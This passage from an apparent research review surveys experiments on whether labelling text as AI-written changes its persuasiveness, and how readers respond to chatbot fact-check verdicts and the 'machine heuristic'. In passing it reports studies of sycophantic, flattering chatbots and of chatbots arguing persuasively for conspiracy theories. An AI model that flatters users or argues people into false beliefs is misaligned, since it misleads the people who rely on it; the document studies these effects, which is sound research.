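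*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar result for live conversations. Support for a policy rose by 13.1 points among people whose chatbot was labelled as AI and by 12.6 points among those who used the same chatbot without the label. An equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is too small to matter, ruled out a difference of more than 3.7 points either way. Nearly everyone (97.8%) remembered the label. But people who chat with a bot probably already know that it is AI, so they may have learned little from the label.

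Fact-checks also seem to remain persuasive when readers are told that AI was involved. Chae and Tewksbury (2024), in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, ran three online experiments with 3,978 people. Some read fact-checks described as human work, while others read fact-checks described as AI-assisted, meaning either written by an AI or written by a human and retrieved by an AI. Reading them made people better at telling true claims from false ones, even if they did not particularly like AI beforehand. The fact-checks did not change how people felt about the politicians concerned.

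### A post that one person shows another

*Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels* (Teigen, Madsen and colleagues, 2024) reports a different result from a scenario much closer to someone citing a chatbot's answer. The 199 British participants read short dialogues between fictional people. In one, Robert wonders whether to take a drug called Celunova for his stomach. Diane thinks he should, and shows him "an AI-generated post" she has seen online. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how likely Robert was to take the drug.

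GPT-4 wrote every post, but the researchers varied the stated source. They also wrote similar dialogues about finance and politics. These also used invented subjects, so that nobody would already have an opinion.

| Stated source | Health | Finance | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55.8 | 49.8 | 54.6 |
| AI trained on data from the field | 57.3 | 55.0 | 61.7 |
| An average UK citizen | 71.2 | 62.7 | 66.5 |
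| Doctor, financial analyst or political analyst | 76.8 | 69.3 | 73.2 |

The human experts beat both the ordinary AI and the expert AI on all three subjects, and calling the AI an expert made no significant difference. On the health question, an average citizen did about 15 points better than the ordinary AI and 14 points better than the AI trained on medical data. The citizen's advantage was smaller in finance, where it was significant only against the ordinary AI, and it was not significant against either AI in politics.

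These gaps are large, but participants were predicting what Robert would do. They may have believed the post themselves and still expected him to distrust an AI. About 50 people saw each source, so the gaps' exact sizes are also uncertain.

The posts also gave readers little to assess except the source. One told the story of Maria, a teacher whose stomach trouble ended when her doctor prescribed Celunova. An average citizen telling that story may know Maria, but an AI may have made her up. With the ordinary AI label, the story scored 47.9 and a post that used statistics scored 73.7. But statistics did better than stories in general, and on the health question the researchers found no reliable sign that the AI label hurt stories more than statistics.

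### Bad arguments under a human name

An argument can persuade people even when its logic is poor. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 Americans each judged 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy. One argued that the Nepalese should go on fearing snakes because that tradition had kept so many of them alive. Participants rated each comment's logic from 1 to 5 and later rated their trust in the commenter. Each participant saw either the same one of four labels on every comment or no label at all. Whatever the label, people had written all the comments with help from AI.

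| Label | Logic of fallacious comments | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| Written by human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| No label | 2.40 | 2.83 |

Compared with no label, the human label raised the score of a bad argument by almost a full point, while the AI label hardly changed it. Without the unlabelled group, the experiment would have shown only that the AI label scored 0.8 points below the human label, and readers might have wrongly concluded that people hold AI authorship against an argument.

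Sound comments scored about the same under every label, averaging 3.84. So readers who saw the human label rated good reasoning only about half a point higher than bad reasoning, compared with 1.3 points higher for those who saw the AI label. People who saw either of the two labels that named the human first also finished faster, in about 25 minutes instead of 28. Nahar and colleagues think a human name reassured these readers, who then checked the reasoning less.

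The unlabelled comments did surprisingly badly, since most readers of a news site presumably assume that people write the comments. The participants had just read an introduction to fallacies and knew to look for them, which may have made them suspicious of anything without a reassuring label. Ordinary onlookers get no such introduction, and probably fewer than half the comments they see contain a textbook fallacy.

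The researchers gave the same comments and labels to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models differed in how strictly they marked, but the labels had little effect on their ratings.

### Good text with an unpopular name

An experiment in which everyone reads AI-written text can measure the effect of the label, but not whether AI text is better or worse than a person's. To measure both, some AI text must be labelled as human and some human text as AI. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) did this with answers to health questions. In their survey of 142 people, half read answers by health professionals and half read answers by a language model. Each participant saw some answers labelled as a professional's and others labelled as an AI's, and none knew that the labels could be false.

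People trusted the language model's answers more than the professionals', but they trusted any answer more when it was labeled as a professional's. It made no difference whether the question was about general health, symptoms or treatment. A laboratory study with 40 people gave similar results. If the two effects add, people would trust a chatbot's answer most when it appears under a human name, as it does when someone pastes an answer and passes it off as their own.

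Older experiments on health campaigns show the same conflict. Lim and Schmälzle (2023), in *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages*, describe Karinshak and co-authors' study of pro-vaccination messages. Without labels, people rated GPT-3's messages as more effective than those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). When messages were labeled as AI-written, people rated them lower than messages labeled as the CDC's or not labeled at all.

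Lim and Schmälzle's own experiment tested anti-vaping messages and used only true labels. Of the 142 young adults who took part, those who didn't know the source rated the AI's messages 4.31 out of 5 and human tweets 4.18. Those who knew rated them 4.23 and 4.21. The labels erased most of the AI's already very small lead.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) addresses the strength of the text alone. It combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared language models with human persuaders. On average, the two were about equally persuasive, with a difference of g = 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), where g is a version of d corrected for small samples.

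About three-quarters of the variation among the results behind that average reflected differences between the studies rather than chance. When the researchers allowed for the model and the topic, single messages did worse than conversations, which suggests that a screenshot of a chatbot's answer would too. But they had only 12 results, and they warn that the analysis may have fitted noise. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All of them are now old, and newer ones may well write better arguments.

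### A label that raised belief in false claims

An experiment in China found that AI labels could make false information harder for readers to catch, although governments often justify the labels as a way to help readers catch it. Lin and Zhang, writing in the *Journal of Science Communication*, gave 433 people eight posts about food safety and disease in the style of Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X. GPT-4 wrote four accurate posts based on articles from an official debunking site and four false ones based on the rumours those articles debunked. Software randomly assigned posts to appear with or without a red notice stating that the post "was detected as being generated by AI".

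Participants rated each post's credibility from 1 to 5. The notice lowered ratings of accurate posts by about 0.2 points. It raised ratings of false posts, and the published coefficients imply that this rise was about 0.7 points.

Lin and Zhang suggest that the notice made false claims seem to come from an objective machine, but made good science writing seem to lack the human expertise readers expect from it. They add that Chinese readers tend to think well of AI, which might explain why Western studies had not found the pattern. The notice lowered ratings of accurate posts more among people with more negative views of AI.

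A simpler possible explanation is that the label merely made readers less sure of their first impressions. The researchers had chosen accurate posts that people found credible in a pretest and false posts that people found doubtful, so this uncertainty would pull both sets of ratings towards the middle, lowering them for the accurate posts and raising them for the false ones. Under either explanation, the label made people worse at telling the two apart. But the study used only eight posts on two subjects, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

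This result also seems at odds with the experiment on fallacies, in which the AI label did not help bad arguments, though the tasks were different. A careful reader can spot a fallacy in the text itself, but most readers have to trust somebody to know whether a way of washing vegetables removes pesticide.

### Conversations with an "expert"

In conversations about conspiracy theories, the effect of the label seems to depend on the topic or on how well the deception works. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that most experts reject. Each then exchanged two rounds of messages with GPT-4o, which argued against the belief. Some participants read that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert.

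Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5. The label made no significant difference. In their comments afterwards, 45% of the people in the expert group clearly described a human, while 21% suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. Boissin and colleagues conclude that the facts and evidence persuade people, and that a human who could produce them as readily would be equally persuasive.

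Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, then repeated the procedure with 554 people, using Claude Sonnet 4 and conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Confidence in the theories fell by about 7 points when participants thought they were talking to an AI and by about 13 when they thought they were talking to a person. The researchers had expected the AI label to do better, because people might feel less need to save face in front of a machine.

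Ballot and colleagues offer two reasons for the difference from the earlier study: health matters more to people personally, and the public may have grown warier of chatbots. Participants also saw the AI as less neutral than the supposed human.

Ballot and colleagues also deceived participants much more thoroughly. Boissin and colleagues never stated that the expert was human, whereas Ballot and colleagues introduced a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker, invented a reason for the conversation, and added delays and spelling mistakes. That makes their study the better test of a human label. But they dropped 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a person, leaving about 180 in the human group, and those who remained may have been easier to convince of anything. If the 87 had been kept and had not changed their minds at all, the average fall in the human group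 would have been about 9 points, much closer to the 7 points under the AI label.

Even so, the chatbot reduced belief when participants knew it was an AI. Belief didn't fall in a group that chatted with it about the fire brigade instead. In this experiment, the AI label may have made the arguments less persuasive, but it didn't eliminate their effect.

### Why the results differ

Studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Labels tend to lower ratings of the source more than the effect of the message, as Aydin and Malle found with legal advisers. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) shows this for flattering chatbots. A plain AI label had no effect. Warnings that the chatbot tended to flatter users lowered trust in it by up to d = 0.18 but had little effect on how far people followed its advice.

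People can rate AI lower on some qualities than on others. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) finds that people thought AI advice acknowledged risks about as well as an expert's did, and rated it lower mostly on authority, safety and credibility. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that the label made content seem less accurate but had limited other effects.

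Whether a text is attributed to a person or to AI may affect readers' intentions more than their attitudes. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and human communicators changed attitudes equally, but AI was less effective at changing intentions. Teigen and colleagues asked whether Robert would take a drug, and Gallegos and colleagues asked whether participants supported a policy. The F# thread could involve attitudes or intentions, depending on whether the reader is curious or has a project to start.

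However, the choice of measure can't fully explain why some studies find a label effect and others don't. Gallegos and colleagues also asked about accuracy and found no effect, while Ballot and colleagues measured belief and found one.

Topic explains some of the rest. Health produced the largest gaps in the dialogues about Robert and others, and most experiments in which a label had a negative effect were about health. In *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), 1,500 people read public health messages, and those who knew from the start that an AI had written them found them less credible and retained 17% less of the information. If health is a special case, naming a chatbot as the source would probably weaken an argument about programming languages less than one about stomach pills.

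The wording of both the human and the AI label also matters. Readers hold the AI to a different standard when the human text is labelled "written by a policy expert" than when it is labelled "written by an average citizen", and to a higher standard than either when it is attributed to a doctor. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* describes a study in which people found messages labelled "AI-generated" less credible than those labelled "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced". The AI did well in the policy experiment, where it was described as an expert, but that word may not be the reason, since a similar description helped the AI little in Teigen and colleagues' dialogues.

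A label can also change what the content is worth as evidence. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which warning labels on AI-generated images lowered belief in the claims they implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. That reaction is sensible, because a picture is evidence of an event only if a camera recorded it. Similarly, the story of Maria's recovery is evidence only if it happened. But the argument that fixed values prevent a common kind of bug is equally good whether it comes from ChatGPT or a person.

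If this is right, an AI label should make a cited answer less persuasive by the smallest amount when the answer gives reasons that an onlooker can check. Two other results are consistent with this. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes three studies by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, but strong arguments partly offset the effect. In *AI Claims Authority*, Chen, Dai and Mou (2026) compared corrections that used evidence with corrections that appealed to authority, and found that an AI's appeal to authority was associated with lower credibility.

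### "Written by AI" and "I asked an AI and it agrees with me"

All these labels describe who wrote a text. Someone who posts "I asked ChatGPT and it agrees with me" is instead claiming that a second source has considered the question and reached the same view. If an onlooker believes this, the citer's own argument is unchanged but now has a second source supporting it.

Researchers should therefore compare the post with and without the endorsement. Suppose the programmer's argument for F# moves readers by 5 points on its own, by 6 with "ChatGPT agrees" added, and by 8 with "my colleague on the compiler team agrees" added. ChatGPT's endorsement would help less than the colleague's, but it would still help. An experiment that only compares human and AI authors can't measure that 1-point gain.

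Experimenters don't seem to have tested such an endorsement directly. Diane's post about Celunova comes closest, because one person uses an AI's text to persuade another, but she came across the text online and never claims to have asked an AI anything. In the fallacy experiment, readers took the label "human with AI assistance" to mean that a person had the ideas and an AI polished them. They accepted bad arguments with that label as readily as those attributed to a human alone. But help with writing is not the same as agreement, and this result doesn't show how readers judge a person who admits to using AI.

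A person in an argument also has an obvious motive, but most of the labels don't mention one. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that in the live chats about policy, telling people the chatbot was trying to persuade them reduced its effect, while telling them it was an AI did not. Onlookers in a thread can see which side the programmer citing the chatbot is on without being told.

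## Fact-check experiments: what readers believe after seeing a chatbot's verdict

Many cited answers are verdicts rather than arguments. One person posts a claim, and another replies with a chatbot's verdict that it is true or false. Fact-check experiments reproduce most of this situation. Participants read a claim beside a verdict they didn't ask for and can't question, then say whether they believe the claim. The main difference is that no other person is citing the verdict to them.

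Because verdicts can be wrong, researchers usually measure discernment rather than only how far verdicts shift people's beliefs. Discernment is the share of true claims that people believe minus the share of false ones they believe. Someone who believes 60% of true headlines and 35% of false ones has a discernment of 25 percentage points. Readers who believe every headline or none of them score zero.

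### ChatGPT's verdicts on forty headlines

The best-known experiment, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024), used ChatGPT 3.5, which is now a very old model. The researchers chose 40 real headlines about American politics. Half were true and half false, and half favored each party. They gave ChatGPT each headline once, followed by the question, "Do you think that this is likely to be true?"

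In March 2023 the researchers showed the headlines to three groups. One group saw only the headlines. Another saw ChatGPT's answer under each headline and knew where it came from, and the third could click a button to reveal the answer. In 2024 the researchers added a fourth group at reviewers' request, which saw fact-checks written by a human. The four groups had 2,159 Americans in total. About half of them said whether they believed each headline, and the others said whether they would share it on social media.

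ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false. Yet people who saw its answers were no better at telling true headlines from false ones than people who saw no answers. Their discernment was 4.5 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.0 points lower to 0.9 higher, so the difference could be due to chance. Discernment in sharing hardly changed. The human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points for belief (d = 0.50) and 9 points for sharing (d = 0.35).

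### Why catching 90% of false headlines did not help

The 90% figure means little without ChatGPT's record on true headlines, because a program that called every headline false would catch all the false ones. Of the 20 true headlines, ChatGPT called three true and four false. It was unsure about the other 13, and often wrote that the event was possible but that it had no information about it.

The table compares people who always saw ChatGPT's answers with people who saw none, in percentage points.

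| Headline and ChatGPT's answer | Headlines | Change in belief | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, judged true | 3 | no clear change | +11.1 |
| True, unsure | 13 | no clear change | no clear change |
| True, judged false | 4 | −12.8 | no clear change |
| False, unsure | 2 | +9.1 | +9.8 |
| False, judged false | 18 | no clear change | no clear change |

The two clear changes in belief both made people less accurate. Belief fell by 12.8 points for four of the 20 true headlines, which lowered average belief in true headlines by about 2.6 points. It rose by 9.1 points for two of the 20 false headlines, which raised average belief in false headlines by 0.9 points. Together, these changes account for 3.5 points of the 4.5-point drop in discernment. However, the researchers had not planned this breakdown in advance, and some categories contain very few headlines.

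Of the 15 headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about, 13 were true. A reader who believed every headline except those that ChatGPT called false would have been right about 34 of the 40. But participants had no way of knowing this, and their belief rose for the two false headlines in the unsure group but not clearly for the 13 true ones. Perhaps "it is possible that" sounds like mild support when a headline seems far-fetched. With only two headlines, something particular to them could also explain the result.

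DeVerna and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT did worse on the true headlines because they were more recent, so its training data was less likely to cover them. They call this the "breaking news problem".

It is harder to explain why ChatGPT's 18 correct verdicts on false headlines had so little effect. The human fact-checks also left belief in false headlines almost unchanged, and most of their benefit came from a 15.6-point rise in belief in true ones. ChatGPT could produce little of that benefit because it confirmed only three true headlines.

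The human fact-checks opened with a plain statement such as "The above claim is True", went on to the publisher's reputation, and gave the right verdict each time. Participants did not learn that a human had written them, and saw them a year after the other groups saw ChatGPT's answers. The experiment therefore shows that correct, definite verdicts helped readers more than vague and sometimes mistaken ones, but not that readers prefer a human's verdict to a chatbot's.

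The average effect also understates how much someone could sway readers by choosing which answers to post. Someone who wanted to discredit true stories could have posted only the four mistaken verdicts, which lowered belief by about 13 points. Someone defending one of the two false stories that ChatGPT was unsure about could have presented its answer as support.

### Readers who chose to look

Participants who could click a button to reveal the chatbot's answers resemble onlookers who can open a shared link or ignore it. They revealed slightly more than half the answers on average, but few people were close to that average. About half of them revealed nearly every answer, 37 out of 40 on average, and the rest revealed only seven or eight.

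Many people still believed a false headline after reading a chatbot answer that correctly called it false. People who opened such an answer were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than people who left the answer closed. The answers probably did not cause this difference, because people chose which ones to open. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that some had already made up their minds and wanted the chatbot to confirm their view, or wanted to see whether it would get the answer wrong.

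The option to see the chatbot's verdicts did not improve discernment either. The group that had it scored within 0.3 points of the group that saw only headlines. So someone who links to a chatbot's answer may reach few undecided readers, and those who click may already agree with the post.

### Grok and Perplexity

By 2025, people on X were publicly asking chatbots to fact-check posts. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) studied these requests in *@Grok Is This True?*. They also ran a survey experiment, preregistering their plan before they collected the data. The 1,592 American participants saw fact-checks from Grok or Perplexity, an AI search engine that also answers questions on X.

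The chatbots' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate. Renault and colleagues describe the effect as comparable in size to those found in studies of professional fact-checking. Those were separate experiments that used different claims and often different scales, so the comparison can't show that the same readers would treat chatbot and professional verdicts alike.

When participants knew which chatbot had produced a fact-check, Democrats and Republicans responded differently to Grok but not to Perplexity. Republicans were presumably more receptive to Grok, since they also send it more fact-checking requests. If so, someone citing a fact-check gains or loses part of the audience just by naming Grok, and could avoid this by asking Perplexity or by writing only that "an AI" had checked the claim.

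Older experiments found a partisan difference even without a well-known chatbot's name attached. University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) describes two large online experiments in the US and the UK, using news from 2020 and 2022. AI fact-checkers generally lowered belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and often gave more weight to the news source's reputation. The experiments mostly predate ChatGPT, and participants probably saw "AI" as less political than people now see "Grok".

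### Why one experiment found a benefit and the other did not

The two studies could get different results even if readers responded to each verdict in the same way. Suppose every verdict shifts belief by 10 points in the direction it points. If 90% of the verdicts are right, beliefs become more accurate by 8 points on average, because there are nine helpful shifts for every harmful one. If 55% are right, the average gain is only 1 point, which an experiment could easily fail to detect. The average improvement in accuracy therefore depends on both how persuasive the verdicts are and how often they are right.

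The newer chatbots, Grok and Perplexity, had a large advantage because they can search for recent news, while ChatGPT 3.5 could not look anything up. According to *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), a September 2026 version of Renault and colleagues' paper, retitled *Fact-checking using AI*, found that Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers about as closely as the professionals agreed with one another.

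The newer verdicts are probably also more definite. Wack and Warren collected Grok's replies from January and February 2026 to people on X who asked it to verify a post, and used Claude to classify the replies. The table shows the results next to ChatGPT 3.5's answers to DeVerna and colleagues.

| Answer | ChatGPT 3.5, on 40 headlines | Grok, on 24,439 posts |
|---|---|---|
| True | 7.5% | 40.0% |
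| False | 55.0% | 37.9% |
| Unsure or mixed | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Declined | none | 2.1% |

The table shows that an onlooker today is much more likely to see a clear ruling, and about as likely to see a claim confirmed as to see one rejected. The confirmations matter because nearly all the benefit of the human fact-checks came from confirming true headlines. The table doesn't show which model is better, because the claims were different.

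Mixed rulings are still hard to interpret. Wack and Warren had Perplexity check a sample of posts that Grok had given a mixed ruling. Perplexity could resolve 167 of them and rated 100 of those accurate.

Readers also have more reason to take a chatbot's confirmation seriously if it doesn't confirm every claim. Wack and Warren asked 1,000 American adults how often Grok rates a claim as true. The median answer was between 45% and 54%, close to the real figure, so the respondents don't seem to think Grok confirms every claim.

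Renault and colleagues' result is about the accuracy of beliefs, while DeVerna and colleagues' earlier experiment also measured sharing. In that experiment, a correct "true" verdict made people more willing to share a headline but did not clearly make them more likely to believe it. Someone in a thread might likewise repost a claim because they can now cite a chatbot's verdict, even if they are no surer that the claim is true.

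### When the verdict is wrong

Better models make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes may still mislead readers, as they did in DeVerna's study. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports three preregistered studies in which people discussed a conspiracy theory with a chatbot. A chatbot that argued for the theory could be about as persuasive as one that argued against it. A single verdict would presumably persuade people less than a conversation.

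Mistakes remain common on difficult or very recent claims. DeVerna led a later study that tested whether newer models could reproduce PolitiFact's ratings, which distinguish several degrees of truth (summarised in Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*). Models that relied on their own knowledge scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reasoning and web search did not fix this, but giving the models carefully selected evidence helped a great deal. Matching PolitiFact's ratings is harder than calling a claim true or false, and a model that called a "mostly false" claim "false" would be marked wrong even though it would mislead hardly anyone.

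Chatbots still make mistakes about breaking news. In 2026, Full Fact found that chatbots wrongly described pictures and footage as coming from Iran or Israel, and treated a fake council poster as official. Even if a chatbot gives the right answer once somebody publishes a fact-check, a screenshot from the first day will still show the mistake.

Readers can protect themselves from a wrong verdict if they have evidence to check it against. In *Show Me the Evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) had people without special expertise judge claims with help from an AI system, and varied whether its verdict was right, how certain it was and what kind of explanation it gave. Participants could easily open the underlying evidence, and in every condition they relied on it to check the AI's verdict.

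Onlookers often see no sources for a chatbot's verdict. Only 30.4% of the Grok replies that Wack and Warren classified named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and the rest gave no support. Screenshots make this worse because readers can't click the links in them. Pasting the links under a correct verdict can help a citer convince careful readers.

### Verdicts inside a thread

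In the headline experiments, the verdict comes from the researchers or a platform feature, whereas in a thread another user posts it as a reply. Corrections from ordinary users seem to do little. *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* reports an experiment with 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the UK. Short corrections by other users slightly reduced belief in false posts in Brazil and India, though often not significantly. The effects in the UK were even smaller and not significant.

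A chatbot's verdict could make such a reply more persuasive, because it adds a source other than the person replying. Readers could also ignore the verdict along with the rest of the reply, if they have stopped paying attention to people who correct strangers online. The experiment on user corrections did not include a chatbot, so it doesn't show which is more likely.

A chatbot may correct beliefs better when it replies directly, at least if it tailors the reply to the reader. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), people who received personalised replies from a chatbot were more likely than a control group to move their beliefs towards the truth. This result probably overstates how much a live reply from Grok affects other people reading the thread, because the reply is meant for someone else.

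A few experiments have recreated the look of a social media page but did not measure belief. Hegemann tested how fact-check labels, including AI ones, affected Republicans' engagement with posts that quoted Donald Trump. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), participants opened a Reddit page with a post about updated COVID-19 vaccines, three comments and a built-in AI assistant. Only the assistant differed between the four groups. Participants rated how intelligent and humanlike it seemed and how much they trusted it. They were not asked whether they had changed their minds about vaccines, and trust in a source can be a poor guide to that.

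### When readers know who picked the verdict

In real threads, users can reword a question and get a different answer, which none of these experiments reproduces. The Quint, an Indian news site, described a dispute on X over a post that compared the states of Uttar Pradesh and Tamil Nadu. The woman who wrote the post defended it with a screenshot in which Grok endorsed it as "no agenda, just numbers talking". Another user asked Perplexity, which also judged the claim true. When someone reworded the question, Perplexity's response changed. Yet another user wrote a more detailed prompt and got an answer explaining why the comparison might be misleading.

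Everyone reading that thread knew that the person who posted the screenshot wanted to win the argument. No published experiment appears to have shown people a chatbot's verdict while telling them that someone with a stake in the argument had chosen it. We therefore don't know whether onlookers discount such a verdict, or whether the 13-point effect of ChatGPT's mistakes would persist if a rival had posted them.

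Readers might discount a chatbot's verdict when someone cites it in an argument, since people in the live chats about policy changed their views less when they learned that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. But the verdict may seem independent of the person who posts it, because that person did not write it and the chatbot has nothing to gain. An onlooker who reasons this way will notice the poster's motive but overlook how much choice the poster had over the answer.

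To test whether readers discount a harvested verdict by the right amount, an experimenter would have to tell them how often the chatbot endorses true and false claims, or let them learn this from examples. Readers who then trusted a harvested verdict as much as an honest one would be ignoring selection, and readers who weren't swayed even by an honest verdict would be ignoring useful evidence.

The experiment should also include the opponent's reply. In the Indian thread, onlookers could see both the favourable verdict and the different answer that a new wording produced. The second answer might have led them back to their original opinion, or convinced them that chatbots will agree with anybody. In that case, they might ignore the next verdict even if the person citing it had asked the chatbot only once.

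## Whether people see chatbots as neutral

An onlooker may trust a chatbot's answer because the chatbot has nothing to gain from the argument. Researchers described this reasoning in experiments on news long before ChatGPT existed.

### The machine heuristic

In a 2001 study by the communication researchers Sundar and Nass, people rated news stories higher in quality when they believed a computer, rather than a human editor, had selected them. Sundar later proposed that people use a mental shortcut called the machine heuristic. Waddell (2025), in *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization*, quotes the original definition: if a machine chose the story, "it must be objective in its selection and free from ideological bias". The early evidence was modest, since stories attributed to a computer did not score better for credibility or liking.

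That definition covers selection by a machine, but in a thread the person citing the answer selects it. Researchers now use the term more broadly. *Machine heuristic*, which develops a questionnaire from three studies with 1,129 people, links it to a long-standing assumption that machines perform better than humans. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) points out that chatbots may encourage people to see them as neutral because they have no visible race, gender or class. It also cites research by Li in which people thought bad intentions and self-interest affected algorithms' decisions less than humans'.

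### Machine bylines on political news

People with strong views often think balanced news coverage is biased against their side. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect. If readers regard machines as impartial, the effect should be weaker when an article is credited to a machine.

Cloudy and co-authors tested this in 2021 with a Facebook preview of a story about abortion. *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* (2025) describes the effect they found as indirect. An AI byline strengthened people's belief that machines are objective, and people who held that belief more strongly saw less bias. But participants saw only a neutral headline, so they had little to object to.

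Waddell found a similar chain of effects in 2019 with political stories from Fox News and MSNBC. Stories seemed less biased under a machine's byline, and stories that seemed less biased also seemed more credible. But the machine's involvement also made the author seem less human, which lowered credibility. According to a summary by NewsLab, a site about journalism, a joint byline for a human and a machine did better than either alone. That result may not apply to people who cite a chatbot alongside their own name in an argument, because they are parties to the dispute and reporters normally aren't.

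*Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* later tested a complete article. In two experiments in late 2022, 1,197 Americans read the same balanced piece on gun regulation, attributed to *USA Today*. The byline named a journalist, an AI or both. Readers saw less hostile bias when it named only the AI, but only if they had negative or moderate views of AI. The researchers had predicted that people who liked AI would respond most. Apparently people can dislike AI and still consider it neutral in the gun debate. The joint byline, which had done best in 2019, made little difference.

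Waddell tested this again in July 2023 and no longer found the benefit. 820 Americans read a story about the weather or the stock market, and some versions added a political claim, such as giving President Biden credit for rising share prices. The byline read either "Blake Campbell, reporter" or "Automated Insights, algorithm reporter". On a scale from 1 to 7, readers rated the story's bias at 3.22 under the human byline and 3.11 under the machine byline, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They rated the story slightly more trustworthy under the human byline, at 4.96 against 4.69.

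Waddell also asked participants whether a story written by an algorithm must be objective and free of bias. The average answer was 2.89 out of 7, so people tended to reject the machine heuristic when they saw it written down. Waddell acknowledges that they may still use it without noticing.

Many readers had not noticed the byline. Unless the instructions named the author beforehand, at most 53% of readers could say afterwards whether the author was a human or an algorithm. Only readers who got those instructions trusted the human more than the algorithm. Someone who writes "I asked ChatGPT" in an argument similarly tells onlookers where the answer came from.

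An AI can also seem less biased without seeming more trustworthy. In *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?*, an experiment on political news, people thought AI journalists were less biased than human ones but trusted the humans more.

### Republicans and fact-checks of Donald Trump

Fact-checks of politicians are a harder test of neutrality, because many partisans distrust the people who write them. Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, showed 1,450 Republicans a simulated social media feed. The posts endorsed statements Donald Trump had actually made, most of which were false. Some posts had no fact-check, and others had one from an AI, an independent fact-checker or Community Notes, where a platform's users write the corrections.

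The analysis covered the 1,209 people who engaged with at least some posts. They reacted to, reposted or commented on 57.5% of posts without a label. Fact-checks lowered engagement with misleading posts by 1.8 percentage points on average. The AI label lowered it most, and by reliably more than the independent fact-checkers' labels, which had no reliable effect.

Hegemann suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased than fact-checkers or other users, but the experiment did not measure this. It didn't measure belief either, and comments attacking a post counted as engagement just as praise did. A 2020 study that Hegemann cites found that AI labels made Republicans more likely to share false information, so attitudes may have changed since then.

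### Fact-checkers with a political side

If an AI's fact-check works because the AI seems neutral, a partisan AI should be less effective. He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two partisan chatbots from GPT-5.1 for *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*. One could search only left-leaning news sites and was told to express left-wing principles, and the other was its right-wing counterpart. Both had to start with a verdict and cite professional fact-checkers where possible.

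The 705 American participants rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, asked a left-wing or right-wing chatbot about each one, and rated them again. The researchers did not tell them the chatbots' politics, but did list some of the outlets each one searched, such as *The Guardian* or Breitbart, and most people recognised the slant. In the first study, 412 people used one chatbot for four headlines and the other for the rest. In the second, 293 people chose which chatbot to use, and 89% of liberals chose the left-wing one while 64% of conservatives chose the right-wing one.

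| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, chatbots assigned | Change in trust, chatbot chosen |
|---|---|---|
| True, judged true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False, judged false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True, judged false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, judged true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

The chatbot's politics made little difference to these shifts. The main exception, in the first study, involved true headlines that favoured the other party. When a chatbot correctly confirmed such a headline, trust rose less if the participant saw the chatbot as far from their own politics. This is reasonable, because a left-leaning source's confirmation of good news for the left is weaker evidence than confirmation from a centrist source. The researchers found no such pattern for false headlines.

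He and colleagues suggest that the machine heuristic might explain why partisan chatbots still worked. But most participants had noticed the slant, so they can't simply have assumed that machines are unbiased. They may have responded to the evidence, since almost every answer linked to sources and each chatbot was right about 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the study and the type of headline. The experiment had no human fact-checker for comparison. Participants also asked their own questions, which someone shown a screenshot of a chatbot's answer can't do.

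### Balance, agreement and trust

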